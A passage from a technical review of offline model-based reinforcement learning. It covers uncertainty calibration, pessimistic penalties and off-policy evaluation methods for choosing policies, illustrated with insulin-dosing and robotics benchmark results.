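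$$\text{KS}=\max_{x\in[0,1]}\left|\frac{\#\{i:u_i\le x\}}{n}-x\right|,$$

which is 0 for perfect calibration.

Likelihood measures accuracy and calibration together. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the model states $\sigma$, the expected negative log-likelihood in nats (units of the natural logarithm) is

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi)+\log\sigma+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}.$$

| Stated deviation | Outcomes inside 95% intervals | KS distance | Expected negative log-likelihood |
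|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.16 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 95% | 0 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.16 | 1.74 |

If errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 but the model states a deviation of 0.5, its 95% interval runs from −0.98 to 0.98 and contains only 67% of them. The KS distance is the same whether the model states half or twice the true deviation, so it should be read with a histogram of the quantiles, which cluster near 0 and 1 when the model is overconfident and around 0.5 when it is too cautious. A few very unlikely outcomes can dominate the average log-likelihood, so Kégl and colleagues leave out outcomes with a likelihood below about one in a million and report their share separately.

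Calibration and accuracy can come apart completely. Suppose glucose in the log averages 140 with a standard deviation of 30.

| Model | Standard deviation of errors | Stated deviation | Explained variance | Outcomes inside 95% intervals | Expected negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts 140 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 95% | 4.82 |
| Accurate but overconfident | 5 | 1 | 0.97 | 30% | 13.42 |
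| Accurate, deviation multiplied by 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.97 | 95% | 3.03 |

The model that always predicts 140 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it forecasts the same glucose for every dose. It still has a higher likelihood than the accurate but overconfident model. A developer can correct the overconfidence by multiplying that model's predicted standard deviations by a constant fitted to held-out data, so it makes sense to do this before comparing models by likelihood.

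### Reckless and timid policies

Pessimistic solvers use a model's uncertainty estimates to choose policies. The theory behind MOPO shows that a policy's real return is at least its return in the model after subtracting $\gamma|G(s,a)|$ from each reward, where $G$ is the difference between the average value of the next state under the model and under the true dynamics. Nobody can compute $G$ from a log, so MOPO subtracts $\eta$ times an uncertainty estimate, the largest predicted standard deviation among the ensemble members. MOReL, another method from 2020, measures the largest distance between any two members' predicted means and ends the simulated episode with a large penalty when that distance exceeds a threshold.

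For example, three doses have predicted rewards of 5, 6 and 8 and correct uncertainties of 1, 1.5 and 5. The table shows their rewards after the penalty with $\eta=1$.

| Stated uncertainty | Usual dose | Slightly higher dose | Much higher dose | Dose chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | slightly higher |
| Half the correct value | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.5 | much higher |
| Four times the correct value | 1 | 0 | −12 | usual |

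When the uncertainty estimates are too small, the policy takes too much risk, and when they are too large, it copies the clinicians. Changing $\eta$ can cancel an error in scale that is the same everywhere, but calibration doesn't show which $\eta$ is right, because $\eta$ also converts errors in the predicted state into lost return. No single $\eta$ can correct an uneven error, such as uncertainty that is correct for the usual dose but five times too small for the much higher one.

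Theoretical guarantees avoid this problem by assuming a stronger form of calibration. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) assumes that, with high probability, the true outcome lies within a known multiple of the stated deviation for every state and action at once. A held-out log can test this assumption only for the states and actions it contains.

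### Comparing uncertainty measures in 2021

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested which uncertainty measures are high where the model is wrong. They used D4RL, a benchmark of logs from random, half-trained and expert policies on simulated robots. In the transfer test, they trained models on one policy's log and scored them on logs from other policies. In the exploitation test, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They replayed the imagined states and actions in the simulator to find the true next states. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the squared prediction error.

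| Measure | Transfer, half-cheetah | Transfer, Hopper | Exploitation, half-cheetah | Exploitation, Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest stated variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between two means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
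| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The total standard deviation, which combines noise and ignorance as in the formula above, did best throughout. On half-cheetah, every useful measure was weaker in the exploitation test, which uses the states a solver would seek out. The measures also detected model errors better than they detected unfamiliar states. In 90% of comparisons, the total standard deviation was higher for a rollout step among the 10% with the largest prediction errors than for an ordinary step. For steps among the 10% farthest from the logged data, the figure was 79%. A model can predict well far from its data, and a penalty based on its uncertainty then leaves the policy free to go there.

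Lu, Ball and colleagues found that the main settings cannot be tuned separately:

- **Ensemble size.** Adding members raises any measure that takes a maximum, so the same penalty weight becomes stricter. The total standard deviation changed much less. The size that gave the best correlation with error varied with the robot, the log and the measure.
- **Rollout length.** Errors rose on average over a simulated rollout, but within a single rollout they came in spikes from which the model often recovered. Long rollouts can therefore help if the penalty is large enough at the spikes.
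- **Penalty weight.** The best weight depends on the measure and the rollout length. On one Hopper log, an automated search chose 43-step rollouts with a weight of 39. MOPO's developers had tried only 1 and 5 for each.

The table shows what tuning gained on average across 12 logs, on the scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert.

| How the settings were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
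| MOPO with its original settings | 34.2 |
| One configuration for all logs | 49.0 |
| The better of two configurations for each log | 57.8 |
| Automated search for each log | 65.2 |

The single configuration used 20-step rollouts and the total standard deviation, and it adjusted the penalty weight during training to keep the average penalty near a fixed target, which removes the dependence on the uncertainty's scale. It is the only improvement in the table that did not require choosing settings by each log's true returns, although the analysis behind it had used the half-cheetah and Hopper simulators. Lu, Ball and colleagues left selection by offline evaluation to later work.

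Their search also showed that correlation with error is not enough to choose an uncertainty measure. On Hopper, using the ensemble's total variance as the penalty never led to a high return, but the search selected its square root, the total standard deviation, for two of the four logs. The two rank states almost identically, but the variance makes the largest penalties much larger relative to the rest.

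### Density networks against ensembles

Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl asked whether one well-calibrated model could replace the ensemble. They compared three kinds of model on Hopper logs from D4RL. The autoregressive density network predicts the state variables one at a time, feeding each prediction into the next, so it can learn physical links between them. The plain density network predicts all variables at once as independent Gaussians, and the ensemble consists of three plain networks. After choosing each model's architecture by held-out scores, they trained MOPO policies on it and tuned the rollout length and penalty weight. For the single networks, the penalty was the predicted standard deviation.

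The table uses the same likelihood ratio as the Acrobot study. The half-trained log comes from one fixed policy, and the training-history log contains all the data collected while that policy was learning.

| Log | Model | One-step KS distance | Ten-step KS distance | Likelihood ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Autoregressive | 0.134 | 0.377 | 1141 | 31.3 |
| Random policy | Plain | 0.146 | 0.190 | 976 | 17.5 |
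| Random policy | Ensemble | 0.217 | 0.190 | 304 | 32.0 |
| Half-trained policy | Autoregressive | 0.056 | 0.112 | 1473 | 67.0 |
| Half-trained policy | Plain | 0.117 | 0.084 | 1322 | 33.1 |
| Half-trained policy | Ensemble | 0.233 | 0.143 | 341 | 14.1 |
| Training history | Autoregressive | 0.065 | 0.141 | 575 | 70.6 |
| Training history | Plain | 0.120 | 0.141 | 361 | 33.2 |
| Training history | Ensemble | 0.190 | 0.115 | 219 | 29.0 |

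Benechehab and colleagues identify the likelihood ratio and the one-step KS distance as the held-out metrics most closely linked to the final score. Both ranked the three models correctly on the half-trained and training-history logs. One-step explained variance could not have done so, because it exceeded 0.99 for every model and was slightly higher for the plain network than for the autoregressive one. On the random policy's log, however, the ensemble had the worst calibration and the highest score.

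The ensembles overestimated their uncertainty, with quantiles bunched around 0.5. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's predicted standard deviation already covers its error, so adding the disagreement between members makes the forecast too wide. A short calculation supports this. An outcome's quantile under the combined forecast is the average of its quantiles under the three members. If the members are calibrated and their errors are independent, this is an average of three uniform variables, and its KS distance from uniform is 0.18, close to the measured 0.19 to 0.23.

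These results conflict with the Acrobot study, where ten-step explained variance was among the best predictors of control performance. Here the autoregressive network often predicted worse over ten steps but produced better policies. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that only one-step errors matter to a solver that learns values from single transitions, whereas the Acrobot planner compared whole ten-step sequences. This can't be the full explanation, because the autoregressive network's best policies used 100-step rollouts on three of the four logs, and errors accumulate over rollouts that long.

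The evidence comes from one robot, three kinds of model and three random seeds. A random ordering of three models would be right one time in six. Benechehab and colleagues kept the policy with the highest true return seen during training, and they acknowledge that some differences depend on a couple of lucky seeds. A link between one-step calibration and return is plausible, but this study can't establish how strong it is.

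### States that the log does not contain

The main objection to calibration as a proxy also applies to held-out error. Coverage of 95% on logged states is weak evidence of coverage on the states a new policy will reach.

Defenders reply that an ensemble's members agree where they have data and diverge elsewhere, so the uncertainty should grow where it is needed. *UNIQ* (2026) repeats this argument but adds that the scale of the disagreement depends on the task. It corrects the scale by conformal calibration, using errors on held-out data. The correction is guaranteed only for data like the held-out data, so it does not answer the objection.

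The transfer test of Lu, Ball and colleagues gives the reply some support, since rank correlations of about 0.8 held up on data from other policies. Someone with a single log could run a similar check by training on some clinicians' records and measuring calibration on the records of others with different habits. This tests only the differences between clinicians, and a new policy may act unlike any of them.

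Results for latent world models are less encouraging. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied models with a recurrent latent state and found that disagreement between ensemble members captures local uncertainty but not the error that builds up over long rollouts. The rollouts drifted towards well-covered latent regions, where the members agreed even as their predictions moved away from the real dynamics.

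Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested three DINO-WM predictors on PushT and measured errors as distances in the simulator. The rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and their error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead, but 0.22 by step 15 of an imagined rollout. With unfamiliar actions, which a new policy brings, the error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large as with familiar ones, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large.

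They also changed the simulator partway through a run and compared the result with the same run unchanged. The residual in the table is the difference between the prediction and the observation that followed.

| Change | Position error | Residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | ×2.79 | ×2.08 | ×0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | ×1.45 | ×1.30 | ×1.07 |
| Block shoved aside | ×11.2 | ×5.08 | ×1.00 |

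A change in lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of these changes did. Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the predictors, which had learned to make little use of the block's motion. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all sign of that motion, changed the one-step error by only a few percent. The training data contained a single friction value, so using the motion would have improved their predictions little. Because they all ignored the same evidence, adding more predictors trained in the same way would probably not help.

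The ensemble had only three members, trained for about 5% as many steps as the released model, and the study covered one task. Khan and Šiljak do not claim that MOPO or MOReL fail, since those methods work on low-dimensional states. The residual did respond to the changes, but it is available only after the system has acted. It can therefore warn an operator during deployment but cannot help choose a configuration beforehand.

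### Perfect calibration and a failed policy

Even correct uncertainty estimates in every state would not guarantee a good policy. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu et al., 2024) replaces the learned model with the true dynamics. This removes all model error and uncertainty, so the penalties vanish and all penalty-based methods become the same algorithm. The table compares MOBILE, a later penalty-based method, with RAVL, the paper's own method, which is pessimistic about values instead of dynamics.

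| Log | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, half-trained policy | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert policies | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

A better model with smaller, correct uncertainty can produce a worse policy if the solver stays the same. These solvers simulate only a few steps from each logged state, so some states can be reached only on the last step. The solver uses the values of those states to train the values of earlier ones but never corrects them, and the policy learns to move toward any that are overestimated. These states usually lie far from the log, where uncertainty tends to be higher, so the uncertainty penalty had been suppressing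 them by accident.

Another option is to use longer rollouts. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty and used disagreement only to end a rollout, once the disagreement exceeded the highest value found on the logged data. This rule depends on how disagreement ranks states and actions, so a constant error in scale does no harm. Many rollouts ran for hundreds of steps. Their method, NEUBAY, trains a policy with memory on 100 models so that it can adapt after deployment. The table shows the average score on 12 D4RL logs as the researchers changed one setting at a time.

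| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Number of models: 100, 20, 5 | 80.1, 71.6, 65.9 |
| Penalty weight: 0, 0.2, 1, 5 | 80.1, 80.4, 73.1, 57.4 |
| Share of logged data below the cut-off: 100%, 99.9%, 99%, 90% | 80.1, 69.6, 45.1, 22.5 |

Stricter cut-offs shortened the rollouts, and the solver again overestimated values. Ni and colleagues used the true return to choose two other settings for each log, so a developer without trials should expect lower scores.

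The best penalty weight varied widely between tasks. On the half-trained Hopper log, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On four maze tasks, every penalty weight tested lowered the average score from 43.2 to 12.0 or less. The penalty is a solver setting that doesn't change the ensemble's calibration, so a calibration score cannot show whether adding it helps.

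## Estimating a policy's value from logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates the return of the finished policy, so it can distinguish between configurations with similar calibration and cross-entropy. In principle, it provides a single metric for comparing choices of any setting, from the architecture of the dynamics model to the rule for choosing actions at run time.

A developer can run the policy inside a learned dynamics model and average the simulated returns, but the model's errors carry over into the estimate. The methods below use the logged rewards without a dynamics model.

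### Reweighting the logged episodes

Importance sampling gives more weight to logged episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. Let $\tau$ be an episode, $G(\tau)$ its discounted return, $b$ the behaviour policy, and $p_\pi(\tau)$ the probability of the episode under policy $\pi$. Then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_b(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\,G(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_b\left[\rho(\tau)\,G(\tau)\right],$$

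$$\rho(\tau)=\frac{p(s_0)\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_0)\prod_t b(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

The environment's transition probabilities cancel in the ratio $\rho(\tau)$, so the developer needs only the two policies' action probabilities to compute it. The estimate is the average of $\rho(\tau)G(\tau)$ over the logged trajectories.

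The weight $\rho$ averages 1, but it is a product of one factor per decision, so its variance grows exponentially with episode length. Suppose clinicians choose the higher of two doses half the time and the new policy chooses it 70% of the time. Each factor is then 1.4 for the higher dose or 0.6 for the lower, and its square averages 1.16. After $T$ decisions the variance of the weight is $1.16^T-1$, and a log of $n$ episodes gives an estimate roughly as precise as $n/1.16^T$ episodes collected by the new policy.

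| Decisions per episode | Variance of the weight | What 10,000 logged episodes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 2,270 |
| 20 | 18.5 | 514 |
| 50 | 1,670 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.8 million | less than 1 |

Several changes reduce the variance. The reward at step $t$ can be weighted by only the factors up to step $t$, because later decisions cannot affect it. Dividing by the sum of the weights, or capping them, also helps but adds some bias. Newer methods avoid the long product by estimating how much more often the new policy visits each state than the behaviour policy does. Paine and colleagues point out that these methods can require a difficult optimisation themselves.

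Importance sampling also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, which few logs contain. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) give the example of a business that mixes learned rules with hand-written ones in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*. Fu and colleagues estimate the missing probabilities by behavioural cloning. Importance sampling is also not well defined for policies that always take the same action in a given state, according to Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*. Fu and colleagues add artificial noise to such policies so that every logged action has some probability.

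### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the weights by learning a critic, a function $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Paine and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Start with a critic network $Q$ and a frozen copy $\bar Q$.
2. Draw a batch of logged transitions $(s,a,r,s')$.
3. For each one, compute the target $y=r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',\pi(s'))$, or $y=r$ if the episode ended.
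4. Adjust $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$.
5. Every 100 updates, copy $Q$ into $\bar Q$.
6. After a fixed number of updates, average $Q(s_0,\pi(s_0))$ over the initial states in the log. This average is the estimated return.

Suppose a clinician gave two units, the reward was −2, and $\gamma=0.99$. The policy would give three units in the next state, and $\bar Q$ predicts −40 for that dose. The target uses the policy's next dose, not the clinician's, so it is $-2+0.99\times(-40)=-41.6$. If the critic currently predicts −45 for the logged dose, an update that moves this prediction a tenth of the way to the target gives −44.66.

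The value of −40 is reliable only if the log contains doses of three units in similar states. Otherwise, the network extrapolates. If it estimates −10 instead, the target becomes −11.9, and the error spreads to the estimated value of the logged dose and then to those of earlier decisions.

The effect on the final estimate has an exact form. Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the amount by which the finished critic exceeds its own target on average:

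$$\delta(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\right].$$

Adding up $\gamma^t\delta$ along an episode that the policy runs cancels every critic value except the first, which leaves

$$\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\delta(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Suppose $\delta$ has an average size of $\epsilon$ on the log, and the policy visits no state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the log does. The estimate is then wrong by at most $C\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\epsilon=0.1$ and a policy that visits each pair as often as the log does ($C=1$), this bound is 1 with $\gamma=0.9$ and 10 with $\gamma=0.99$. With $C=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it is 50. If the policy takes actions that the log lacks, there is no bound.

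Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) ran the first detailed comparison of a broad range of estimators in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. According to Paine and colleagues, the study found FQE surprisingly effective for such a simple method. They add that the environments were relatively simple and that the study mostly measured squared error, not how well the estimators selected policies.

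### Combining a critic with importance sampling

Doubly robust estimators start from a critic's prediction and use importance sampling only to correct its mistakes. For a single decision, the estimate from one logged example is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a')+\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\left(r-Q(s,a)\right).$$

In the two-dose example, the true rewards are 12 for the higher dose and 6 for the lower, and the critic predicts 10 and 6. The new policy chooses the higher dose 70% of the time, so its true value is 10.2 and the critic's estimate is 8.8.

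| Logged dose | Importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 1.4 × 12 = 16.8 | 8.8 + 1.4 × 2 = 11.6 |
| Lower | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 8.8 + 0.6 × 0 = 8.8 |
| Average | 10.2 | 10.2 |

Both averages are right, but the doubly robust estimates lie much closer together, so they give a more precise answer from a small log. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea from single decisions to sequences. Their estimator works backwards from the last step and replaces $r$ with $r$ plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They proved that the estimate is unbiased and showed that its variance can be much lower than that of importance sampling.

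The weights are still products over all earlier decisions, so the variance is high again when the critic is poor and the horizon is long. Paine and colleagues expect combining the weights with a critic to help little when both fail, as they often do in continuous control from images.

### Testing the estimates on 2,560 policies

In 2020 Paine and colleagues tested whether estimated values could be used to choose among configurations on tasks much harder than those in earlier comparisons. Four of their ten simulated tasks were standard control problems, such as making a walker walk. Four required a robot arm to handle objects it saw only through cameras, and two required a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom to run along a corridor or jump over gaps using images from its own viewpoint. The logs held between 100 and 16,000 episodes. They covered the whole training history of earlier agents,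 so they included failures as well as successes.

For each task, the team trained 64 policies by behavioural cloning, 128 by critic-regularised regression (CRR) and 64 by D4PG. CRR imitates the logged actions, giving more weight to those with high predicted value. D4PG adjusts the policy to maximise the critic's prediction, without keeping it near the logged actions. All three train their critic with the same update, so differences in how well the critics predict returns come from the way the policies are trained.

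The most convenient proxy is the critic that training has already produced. These critics overestimated returns on every task, most for D4PG and least for behavioural cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest estimated returns but the lowest actual returns. A policy trained to maximise a critic moves towards actions whose value the critic overestimates, so $\delta$ is positive in exactly the states and actions that the policy visits. If $\delta$ averages 0.1 along the policy's path and $\gamma=0.99$, the estimate is too high by 10.

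Paine and colleagues then used FQE to train a new critic for each policy on the same log. This considerably reduced the overestimation on all the tasks, probably because the policy was now fixed and could not adapt to the new critic's errors. FQE still overestimated the value of D4PG's humanoid policies by a wide margin, since retraining on the same log adds no evidence about actions missing from it.

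For behavioural cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between the FQE estimates and the true values was above 0.9 on most tasks. Regret@5 was often close to zero for both, and usually far below the regret of a median-quality policy. On the humanoid tasks, the correlation was low for D4PG alone, and it was also low for the three algorithms together because the overrated D4PG policies disrupted the ranking of the others.

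The high correlations were found under favourable conditions, with logs that covered a wide range of behaviour and candidates that ranged from good to very poor. Eight of the settings were training lengths from 50,000 to 225,000 updates, so many candidates were the same configuration at different stages of training. Paine and colleagues did not study how much data reliable selection needs or how the kind of log affects it. They took FQE's own settings from CRR and found the rankings fairly insensitive to FQE's training length, although the estimates for D4PG on one task eventually diverged. Choosing such settings is itself a research question, which *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) also addresses.

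### Temporal-difference error

FQE minimises temporal-difference (TD) error, the average squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and its target $r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$. A developer can compute this error on held-out transitions, just like the prediction error of a dynamics model. Paine and colleagues found that it ranked policies poorly, and suggest that it reflects the quality of the critic more than that of the policy.

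A critic can have a low TD error and still be useless. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 when it grasps an object and 0 otherwise, episodes last 50 steps, and 40% of them succeed. With no discounting, a critic that predicts 0 everywhere misses its target only on the last step of each successful episode, where it is off by 1. Its mean squared TD error is therefore $0.4/50=0.008$, but it gives every action the same value, so it cannot guide a policy. A critic that ranks actions well but misses its targets by 0.1 at every step has a higher error, 0.01.

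A critic can also have a positive TD error and still produce the best policy. Irpan and colleagues point out that applying any increasing function to a perfect critic makes its TD error positive but leaves the order of the actions, and therefore the policy, unchanged.

### Off-policy classification for robotic grasping

Irpan and colleagues therefore looked for a score that depends on how a critic orders actions. They considered tasks that end in success or failure and called an action catastrophic if even a perfect policy could not succeed after it. If a policy takes catastrophic actions at an average rate of $\epsilon$ per step, and chance events ruin a recoverable situation with probability at most $c$ per step, its success rate over $T$ steps is at least

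$$1-T(\epsilon+c).$$

With $c=0$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this guarantees 90% success over 10 steps and nothing over 100.

Logged data doesn't show which actions were catastrophic. Every action in a successful episode must have been recoverable, but a failed episode may contain many good actions and one bad one. Irpan and colleagues therefore borrowed a classification technique for data in which only some of the positive examples are labeled. Their simpler score, SoftOPC, is the critic's average value over the steps of successful episodes minus its average over all steps, with every episode weighted equally. This equals the share of failed episodes times the gap between the critic's averages for successes and failures. If half the episodes succeeded, a critic that averages 0.8 on successes and 0.3 on failures scores 0.25. A critic that averages 5.0 on successes and 4.9 on failures scores 0.05,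 although its values are much higher. The other score, OPC, counts how often the critic's value exceeds a threshold chosen separately for each critic.

In the main test, Irpan and colleagues evaluated 15 models that used camera images to grasp objects from a bin with a real robot arm. Over 714 episodes with objects not seen in training, the models' success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. They computed the scores from 4,000 other real episodes, 40% of them successful. They also scored hundreds of policies in a simulator and 175 saved versions of agents that play the video game Pong. The table gives each score's rank correlation with success.

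| Score | Pong | Simulated grasping, training objects | Simulated grasping, new objects | Real grasping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD error | −0.18 | −0.37 | −0.51 | 0.48 |
| Sum of advantages | −0.32 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| OPC | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| SoftOPC | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

On the real robot, TD error had a correlation of 0.48 with grasp success, so models with larger errors tended to grasp better. A useful error measure should correlate negatively with success. With 15 models, a correlation needs a size of about 0.52 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the result may be noise. The correlation for the sum of advantages, which compares the critic's values for logged actions with those for the policy's own choices, also changed sign between Pong and grasping. Without trials, a developer could not know whether a high value of either score was good or bad.

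SoftOPC uses the critic's values only for logged actions, so the critic's extrapolation to unfamiliar actions cannot inflate the score. This also means that SoftOPC does not evaluate the actions the policy would take. Irpan and colleagues assume that errors on the log reflect errors in the states the policy reaches. They call this a strong assumption but consider it reasonable when the log is broad. Randomness in the environment made the scores less predictive. When the Pong simulator repeated the previous action 25% of the time, SoftOPC's correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.58.

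Paine and colleagues later compared SoftOPC with the average value of the initial states. The average value ranked policies better on nearly every task when both used FQE critics, even though the team had picked the best of several success thresholds for SoftOPC. They suggest the critic's values along failed episodes may be poor because the learned policies behave very differently there. SoftOPC also needs clear successes and failures, which a log of insulin doses does not provide.

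### Benchmarks with good and poor coverage

In 2021, Fu and colleagues, including several members of Paine's team, built a benchmark for comparing estimators. Its two halves differ in how well the logged data covers the policies being evaluated.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Nine control tasks, from cart-pole to a humanoid | Locomotion, mazes and a robot hand |
| Logs | Full training histories of several agents | Random, half-trained and expert policies, human demonstrations, scripted navigation |
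| Policies to evaluate | Trained offline on the same log | Mostly saved during training in the simulator |
| Overlap between log and policy | High | Often low |

Each task comes with 10 to 96 policies of varying quality, and the team measured each policy's true value by running it for at least 1,000 episodes. They reported results for FQE, importance sampling, doubly robust estimation, simulation in a learned model and two methods that estimate ratios of state visits.

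Tuning an offline algorithm partly resembles the first half, because the candidates learned from the same log that will be used to judge them. A hospital's log is closer to the second half, since clinicians, unlike a learning agent, do not try the full range of doses. An estimator's high score on the first half is therefore weak evidence that it would work in a hospital. Fu and colleagues also found that the ranking of the offline algorithms varied a great deal from task to task, so a developer cannot simply adopt the algorithm that did best on another task.

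### Choosing the highest or the lowest critic value

Recent work still uses the critic from training, because it takes no extra work. *From Observation to Intervention*, an October 2026 study of bus holding, ranked configurations by the average critic value in the last pass through the data, then ran each policy for 100 episodes in a simulator built from records of a Chengdu bus route. The rank correlation between critic value and return was 0.67.

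Much of that correlation arose because the critic value clearly separated two clusters of policies, failures with very low returns and successes with returns mostly between −0.25 and −0.18. The table shows the five policies with the highest critic values. Headway variation is the standard deviation of the time between successive buses.

| Rank by critic value | Headway variation (seconds) | Average holding time (seconds) |
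|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 15 |
| 2 | 111 | 18 |
| 3 | 117 | 17 |
| 4 | 98 | 28 |
| 5 | 113 | 44 |
| Best policy overall | 96 | 28 |

An operator who tried all five policies would have found one almost identical to the best, but deploying only the first would have made buses much less regular, though with shorter holds. Conditions in the study suited the proxy. The discount factor was 0.9, so the critic's estimates reached only about ten stops ahead, and the training log came from the same simulator as the tests. The buses in that log were never held, so the researchers treated random delays as holds. These delays did not depend on the state of the route and so covered a wide range of actions.

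The bus critics underestimated returns, the opposite of what Paine and colleagues saw. The bus researchers attribute this to a log dominated by low rewards. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, worried about overestimation and therefore favored low critic values. RAMBO trains its dynamics model both to fit the log and to lower the policy's value, which makes the model pessimistic away from the data. For each log, they compared three configurations that differed in rollout length and in the strength of this pessimism. They picked the one with the smallest sum of the average critic value at the end of training and the variance of that value over the last 100 iterations.

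The table gives total scores over 12 locomotion logs from D4RL, with scores scaled so that an expert gets 100 on each log. The second and third rows are calculated from the scores of individual runs.

| Selection rule | Total score |
|---|---|
| Best of three configurations for each log, by real returns | 826.2 |
| Heuristic, scored on the same runs | 778.0 |
| Best single configuration for all logs, by real returns | 740.1 |
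| Heuristic, scored on new runs | 785.5 |

The heuristic scored about 5% lower than online tuning and achieved somewhat less than half of the possible gain from tuning per log instead of using a single configuration. It chose the best configuration on 6 of the 12 logs, compared with an expected 4 for random choice. Its successes came on the Hopper and Walker2d logs, where some critics diverged to values in the millions or billions. On the four half-cheetah logs, where none diverged, it never chose the best configuration. On six maze logs, the total score fell from 67.0 to 37.8 out of a possible 600. Rigter and colleagues had also used real returns to help narrow the choice to three configurations, so the heuristic's task was easier than it would be in a hospital.

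Choosing the highest critic value worked in one study and choosing the lowest worked in the other, because the critics erred in opposite directions. Without trials, a developer needs some other reason to expect one kind of error rather than the other. Rigter and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on how to select settings offline. Tang and Wiens, whose sepsis study is meant as a practical guide to off-policy evaluation in healthcare, ask researchers to report how they selected their models so that others can reproduce and compare the results.

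### When the estimate is reliable

To keep $C$ small in the bound $C\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the log must contain the states and actions that the policy would visit. Policies trained to stay close to the behaviour policy meet this condition almost by design, and these are the policies that FQE ranked well in the study by Paine and colleagues. A short horizon helps every estimator, because importance weights have fewer factors and a critic's errors add up over fewer steps.

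A developer can act on the first condition before ranking anything, by removing candidates that often choose actions the log lacks. This helps because one badly overrated group of policies can spoil an otherwise good ranking, as D4PG did on the humanoid tasks. On the insulin ward, the developer would drop policies that give large doses to patients with mildly raised glucose and rank the rest by FQE. This may discard the best policy if it departs from what clinicians do.

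A developer can also use the log to partly test the estimator, by cloning the clinicians' policy, estimating its value by FQE and comparing the estimate with the return calculated from the clinicians' recorded rewards. A large gap points to a fault in the estimator or the clone, but a small gap is weaker evidence that the estimator is reliable, because the log covers the clinicians' policy best. The test also misses faults in the records, such as the merged time intervals in the glucose study by Frost and colleagues, because they would distort the clinicians' recorded rewards too.

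## Choosing the estimator, and how much data selection needs

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which estimated returns in the previous section, has its own settings, including network size, learning rate and training length. A developer who tunes a policy by its FQE estimate must therefore tune FQE first, but the log contains no return for the new policy to tune it against. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a chicken-and-egg situation. Tuning FQE with another estimator doesn't solve the problem, because that estimator has settings to tune too.

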